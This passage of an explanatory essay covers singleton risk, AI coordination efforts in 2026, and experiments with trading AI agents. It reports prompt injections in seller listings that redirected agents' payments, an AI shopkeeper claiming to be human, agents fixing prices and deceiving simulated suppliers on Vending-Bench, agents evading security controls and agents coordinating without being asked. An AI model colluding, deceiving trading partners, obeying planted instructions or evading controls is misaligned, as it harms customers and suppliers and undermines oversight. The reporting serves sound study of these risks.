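The computer scientist Mark Miller considers a singleton the greatest danger. In 2025 he debated Yudkowsky in Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Yudkowsky called for an international treaty banning anyone from building superintelligence, while Miller argued that such a ban would make a singleton more likely.

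Miller had explained his fear of central power in *Gaming the Future*, a book he wrote with Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann. Its chapter on Foresight Institute's site, *Defend Against Physical Threats*, begins with the usual argument for a world government. As weapons get cheaper, a few people may become able to kill everyone, and only a worldwide authority could watch them all. The chapter's objection is that this authority would also consist of people, and its power would attract those who most wanted to misuse it. If it destroyed itself, it might destroy everyone else too. Hanson calls this danger collective suicide, and the chapter reports that the temptation to centralize is his best guess for why no civilization from another star has reached us.

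The chapter also says that countries expecting a world government to take over may strike first, so even a well-meant attempt to create one could start the war it was supposed to prevent.

Miller proposes instead that several powers jointly run a network of sensors and defensive machines, which would monitor both possible attackers and each other. The data would stay encrypted unless it matched signs of an attack that everyone had agreed on in advance. If one part of the network misbehaved, the others together could overpower it. Foresight Institute's *Mark Miller* compares this approach to the separation of powers in a constitution.

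The Foresight Institute chapter acknowledges that the first country able to build the network could build one without the safeguards, and that its rivals might strike to prevent this. The book has "no simple answer to this problem" and concedes that the network might itself turn into a permanent military takeover. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) finds the book very optimistic about how cooperative AIs would be.

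Yudkowsky's treaty would not necessarily create a singleton. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants and can withhold help from countries that seek weapons, but it has no army and cannot tax anyone. A similar agency for large data centres could leave states independent in everything else. Miller's objection becomes stronger if inspecting data centres is not enough. If people learn to build dangerous AI with ordinary computers, for example, enforcing the ban would require watching almost everyone.

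### Attempts at coordination in 2026

Events in 2026 suggest that AI companies and governments can agree to share information much more easily than they can agree to slow down. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Companies in a close race would not meet that condition, so a promise like this cannot restrain them.

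In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators and that OpenAI had promised to do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*.

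The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Evaluators, auditors and such a channel can help with the first of Fearon's two causes of war, hidden information, because they make it harder to hide what a project can do and easier to correct a false alarm. They do little about the second, the inability to make binding commitments. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models that September after its own agents had evaded security controls, but no company or government has bound itself to stay behind a rival.

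## What experiments with trading AI agents show

AI agents already bargain, buy and sell. Hanson's picture assumes that they compete, keep agreements, and stay independent of each other when they work for different owners. Experiments have tested all three assumptions, mostly with agents that set prices, shop or run a small business.

### Shopping in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated market from Microsoft in which one agent shops for each customer and another sells for each business. In its larger version, 100 customers each want certain dishes and amenities, such as outdoor seating, from one of 300 Mexican restaurants. A customer's agent searches a list of restaurants, questions their agents, receives offers and pays. At the start, it doesn't know which restaurants have what the customer wants, and the restaurants' agents don't know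 the customer's budget.

A meal is worth twice its average price to the customer if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a customer who pays $18 for a meal that meets them all gains $40 − $18 = $22. If the customer required outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the customer loses the $18.

Two of the models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, brought customers' total gains very close to the maximum when the search gave them the three best-matching restaurants, but did worse with an ordinary keyword search. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, however many they saw.

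The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, 60 to 100 per cent of the time depending on the model, and they rarely took the third. Sellers have little reason to compete on price if buyers don't compare prices. A restaurant that answers a second sooner would beat one that charges two dollars less, and most of the trade could go to whoever has the fastest hardware. Owners might correct this by telling their agents to wait for three offers.

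Sellers could also manipulate some of the agents. Bansal and colleagues let restaurants put fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions for AI agents into their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but hidden instructions often made GPT-4o and two small open models send all their payments to the cheating restaurant. Spreading ownership among millions of people does little to spread control if a stranger can take over their agents with a paragraph of text.

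The market was static, so no agent could learn from earlier purchases or avoid a restaurant that had cheated it. The data were invented, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Stronger and weaker bargainers

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee received $100 and an agent in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to swap the goods.

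Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once and carried out the deals from only one, in which every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In two of the others, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, as their agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 in one version, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

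The people with the weaker agent did not notice. They rated their deals 4.06 on average, on a scale where 4 meant perfectly fair, and people with the stronger agent rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 employees who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 11 preferred what Haiku got for them.

Small gaps like these could matter a great deal in a fast economy. A trader that put all its money into every trade, and gained 12 per cent more than a rival each time, would be almost twice as rich as the rival after six trades. The rival could switch to a better model, but it would first have to notice that it was losing.

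Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions. This is mildly reassuring, because Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that owners may compete to make their agents stubborn. Suppose a deal would create $100 to share. If one agent refuses to take less than $60, the other does best to accept $40. But if both refuse to take less than $60, there is no deal and neither owner gets anything. An owner who could retrain an agent, rather than just instruct it, might still make it that stubborn.

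Colleagues trading cheap goods have little reason to cheat each other. The employees also delivered the goods themselves, so the experiment did not test whether the agents would have honored their deals.

### A shopkeeper that wanted to please

In 2025 Anthropic also let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with help from the start-up Andon Labs. Claude, which was named Claudius for the project, sold tungsten cubes at a loss and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic's report, *Project Vend*, concluded that the company would not hire Claudius.

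The second phase went better, according to Anthropic's later *Project Vend* report (2025). Newer models ran the shop, kept records of customers and costs, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weekly losses became rare. But Claudius was still easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance until an employee pointed out that a US law of 1958 forbids this. When Anthropic moved the experiment to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

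Anthropic suspects that the cause was training to be helpful, which made the models decide like "a friend who just wants to be nice". A shopkeeper that decides this way hardly competes. Later shops have also struggled. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a reporter's account of one that had no customers and was losing money fast.

### High prices without an agreement

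Agents that set prices have the opposite problem, because they may learn not to compete. In what economists call tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without any agreement because each expects a price cut to start a price war. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $16 a day until the other reacts, and then both earn $6 a day. If the reaction takes a day, the undercutter gains $6 and then loses $4 a day. If it takes an hour, the undercutter gains only 25 cents and loses that in the next hour and a half. Even a seller that looks only one day ahead would then keep its price high. Faster minds might therefore compete less on price.

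In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple programs can learn on their own to keep prices high. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that have earned the most. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. With two sellers, they made about 85 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

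These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that competitors could exploit them. Language models don't have to learn from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds, although the instructions asked only for long-run profit. Prices were lower, but still above that level, when the instructions added that a lower price usually sells more. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), Lee and Park tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers, and some also kept prices above the competitive level. Language models can also divide up a market. In an experiment described in *Institutional AI* (2026), simulated firms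 with a memory of past rounds came to specialize in different goods without exchanging messages.

Some evidence comes from real markets. A study of German petrol stations found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had apparently started using pricing software. The researchers had to infer which stations used it from the pattern of price changes, because stations do not announce what software they use.

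Tacit collusion would alter Hanson's economy without ending it. Clans that learned not to undercut each other would keep em wages above running costs and leave some ems without work. Collusion is easier with few sellers. In the experiments of Calvano and his colleagues, the share of the cartel profit fell from 85 per cent with two sellers to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. A thousand clans selling the same skill would probably find collusion much harder, but a narrow skill may have only two or three suppliers.

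Differences between sellers may also make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments put nearly identical agents into very simple markets, whereas real firms use different models, instructions and data. But this protection depends on firms buying from different developers. Hadfield and Koh suggest that one developer could sell competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices high together. The firms' prices would then move as if they had merged, even though they had separate owners and didn't need to communicate.

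### Cartels and broken truces

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test with more room for dishonesty, gives a model $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending-machine business. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and answer complaints. GPT-6 Astra holds the record with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much (cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*).

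In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can send each other emails, goods and money. Futurism reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel there to fix prices. In July, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 proposed or joined several schemes to coordinate prices and then broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later it again suggested setting minimum prices and dividing up the products.

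The model that broke the most truces did not win. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Human cartels also often break up because members break their agreements, and customers benefit when they do. So the broken truces are partly evidence that the agents still competed.

The models' treatment of suppliers is harder to excuse. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three newer models played four arena games in September without colluding, but all of them deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed to. Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to conceal duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and it won three of the four games.

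The suppliers were simulated, and the score was the final bank balance. Hanson assumes that contracts hold because courts enforce them, so behaviour in a game that rewards only money does not refute him. But it suggests that honesty alone would not make today's agents keep agreements when they could profit greatly by breaking them.

### Copies of one model

Shulman's superorganisms, Dai's giant firms and many fears of a sudden merger all depend on copies siding with each other. In Project Deal, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 representing different people haggled in earnest. Deals between two Opus agents averaged $18.63, compared with $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent. The one hint of fellow feeling came from an agent selling 19 ping-pong balls for $3, which wrote that it loved the idea of their going to "a fellow Claude". But the employee represented by the buying agent had told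 it to buy something for itself, which invited such a reply.

Copies do not always cooperate, even when all of them would gain. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes set up groups in which every agent ran on the same model. Agents took turns giving away some of their resources, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. The group does best if all its agents are generous, but each agent does better by keeping what it has. The most successful agents of each generation survived into the next. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the most cooperative, followed by groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o.

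Telling a model that it is playing with copies of itself can also change what it does. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Olivia Long and Carter Teplica had four models play a game in which players pay into a shared pot, which then grows and is split equally. They told some models that they were playing with another AI agent and others that they were playing with copies of themselves. Mentioning copies changed cooperation significantly, increasing it in some settings and reducing it in others.

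Agents in real deployments can also coordinate when nobody wants them to. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of separately run agents had coordinated without being asked.

Copies of a model share faults more reliably than they share loyalties. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same underlying model. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Sometimes the two agents spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic found that Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius. Another agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful, probably because its job was different from Claudius's.

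Copies could still keep agreements in an unusual way. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Moshe Tennenholtz on games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither gains by changing its program, because the other would then defect. This works without a court, and nobody has to understand the program, because comparing the two files is enough. For AI agents, the comparison would have to cover their instructions and memories as well as the model. Each side would also need proof that the other was running the files it showed.

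### Identity, reputation and payment

Most owners will want to trade with strangers whose agents are not copies of their own. Hadfield and Koh argue that such trade requires institutions that people take for granted. The state of Qin imposed surnames in the fourth century BC, partly to tax people, and companies today must register before they can sue or be sued. AI agents have no comparable system. Hadfield and Koh consider registering each agent to a person or company that is responsible for what it does, or giving agents legal personhood and assets that a court could seize.

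Reputation requires a lasting *identity*. If an agent that cheats a customer out of $50 can start again under a new name for $1, a bad record costs it almost nothing. Copying makes the problem harder, because a million copies could all claim the original's good record. Registration would solve this if all copies shared their owner's record, but one faulty copy could then ruin the reputation of the rest.

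Records also have to be hard to forge. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which players can tamper with the records of their own behaviour. Cooperation then always breaks down among players who live very long, but sometimes survives among those with medium-length lives. This is a problem for AI agents and emulations, which need never age. Erasing old records can sometimes be useful, though, because otherwise everyone may seek out the same few agents with long, spotless histories.

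*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, focuses more on keeping accidents inside the market. It calls linked digital markets of AI agents a "sandbox economy" and uses "permeability" for how much events inside can affect the human economy. If agents trade computing time for credits that nobody can exchange for dollars, a crash affects only the credits, whereas a crash in shares can wipe out people's savings. Automated trading probably worsened the Flash Crash of 2010, in which US shares lost about a trillion dollars within 15 minutes. The paper recommends setting up safeguards in advance, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can react.

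It also proposes giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency, so that all start with equal bargaining power. Project Deal similarly gave everyone $100, and people with the stronger model still got better results. Users would also need agents of roughly equal quality, or inequality would reappear after a few rounds of trade.

Companies have built part of this infrastructure, including several shared standards that Bansal and colleagues list. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to software tools, and Google's Agent2Agent lets agents from different developers exchange messages. Google developed its payment standard, AP2, with more than 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal. AP2 uses "mandates", digitally signed records of what a user has authorized an agent to buy, so a seller can check that the agent has permission to spend. The seller cannot learn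 from a mandate whether the agent's owner has a history of false complaints.

Many sellers on Amazon already use software that changes their prices automatically. Amazon and Expedia have agents that answer customers' questions, and OpenAI has released one that can shop on websites. In late 2025, Bansal and colleagues wrote that such products generally acted for one side of a sale and were built to deal with a human on the other. Developers are now preparing for agents on both sides. Anthropic, for example, publishes a blueprint for building shopping and merchant agents.

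### From supervised agents to agents that own things

The agents in these experiments owned nothing. When Claudius gave away its stock, Anthropic bore the loss and the shop carried on. In an economy where agents had to pay for their own hardware, a shopkeeper that generous would soon stop running, and its owner or rivals would run copies of a tougher agent instead. The kindness of these early agents is therefore the finding least likely to hold in such an economy.

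Tacit collusion would probably carry over to these economies. It has appeared with simple learning programs and with several language models, and the evidence from petrol stations suggests that it also happens outside the laboratory. It requires only that sellers can see each other's prices and expect to compete again, whatever their character. Agents with wealth of their own would have at least as much reason to avoid a price war.

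Honesty is much harder to predict, because it has changed between versions of Claude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors, and did not find it deceiving anyone. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the next model as a step back towards the earlier behaviour. The developer's training evidently has a large effect on honesty, so a market of honest agents could become dishonest when the next model is released.

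The experiments also left out the decisions that matter most to whether a singleton forms. No agent could spend its profits on computing power, make more copies of itself, buy a competitor or bind itself permanently to a partner. Bansal and colleagues suggest extending their market so that agents deal with each other repeatedly and learn from the results. If those agents could also buy computing power and use it to run more copies of themselves, researchers could see whether the number of independent traders stayed high or fell towards one.
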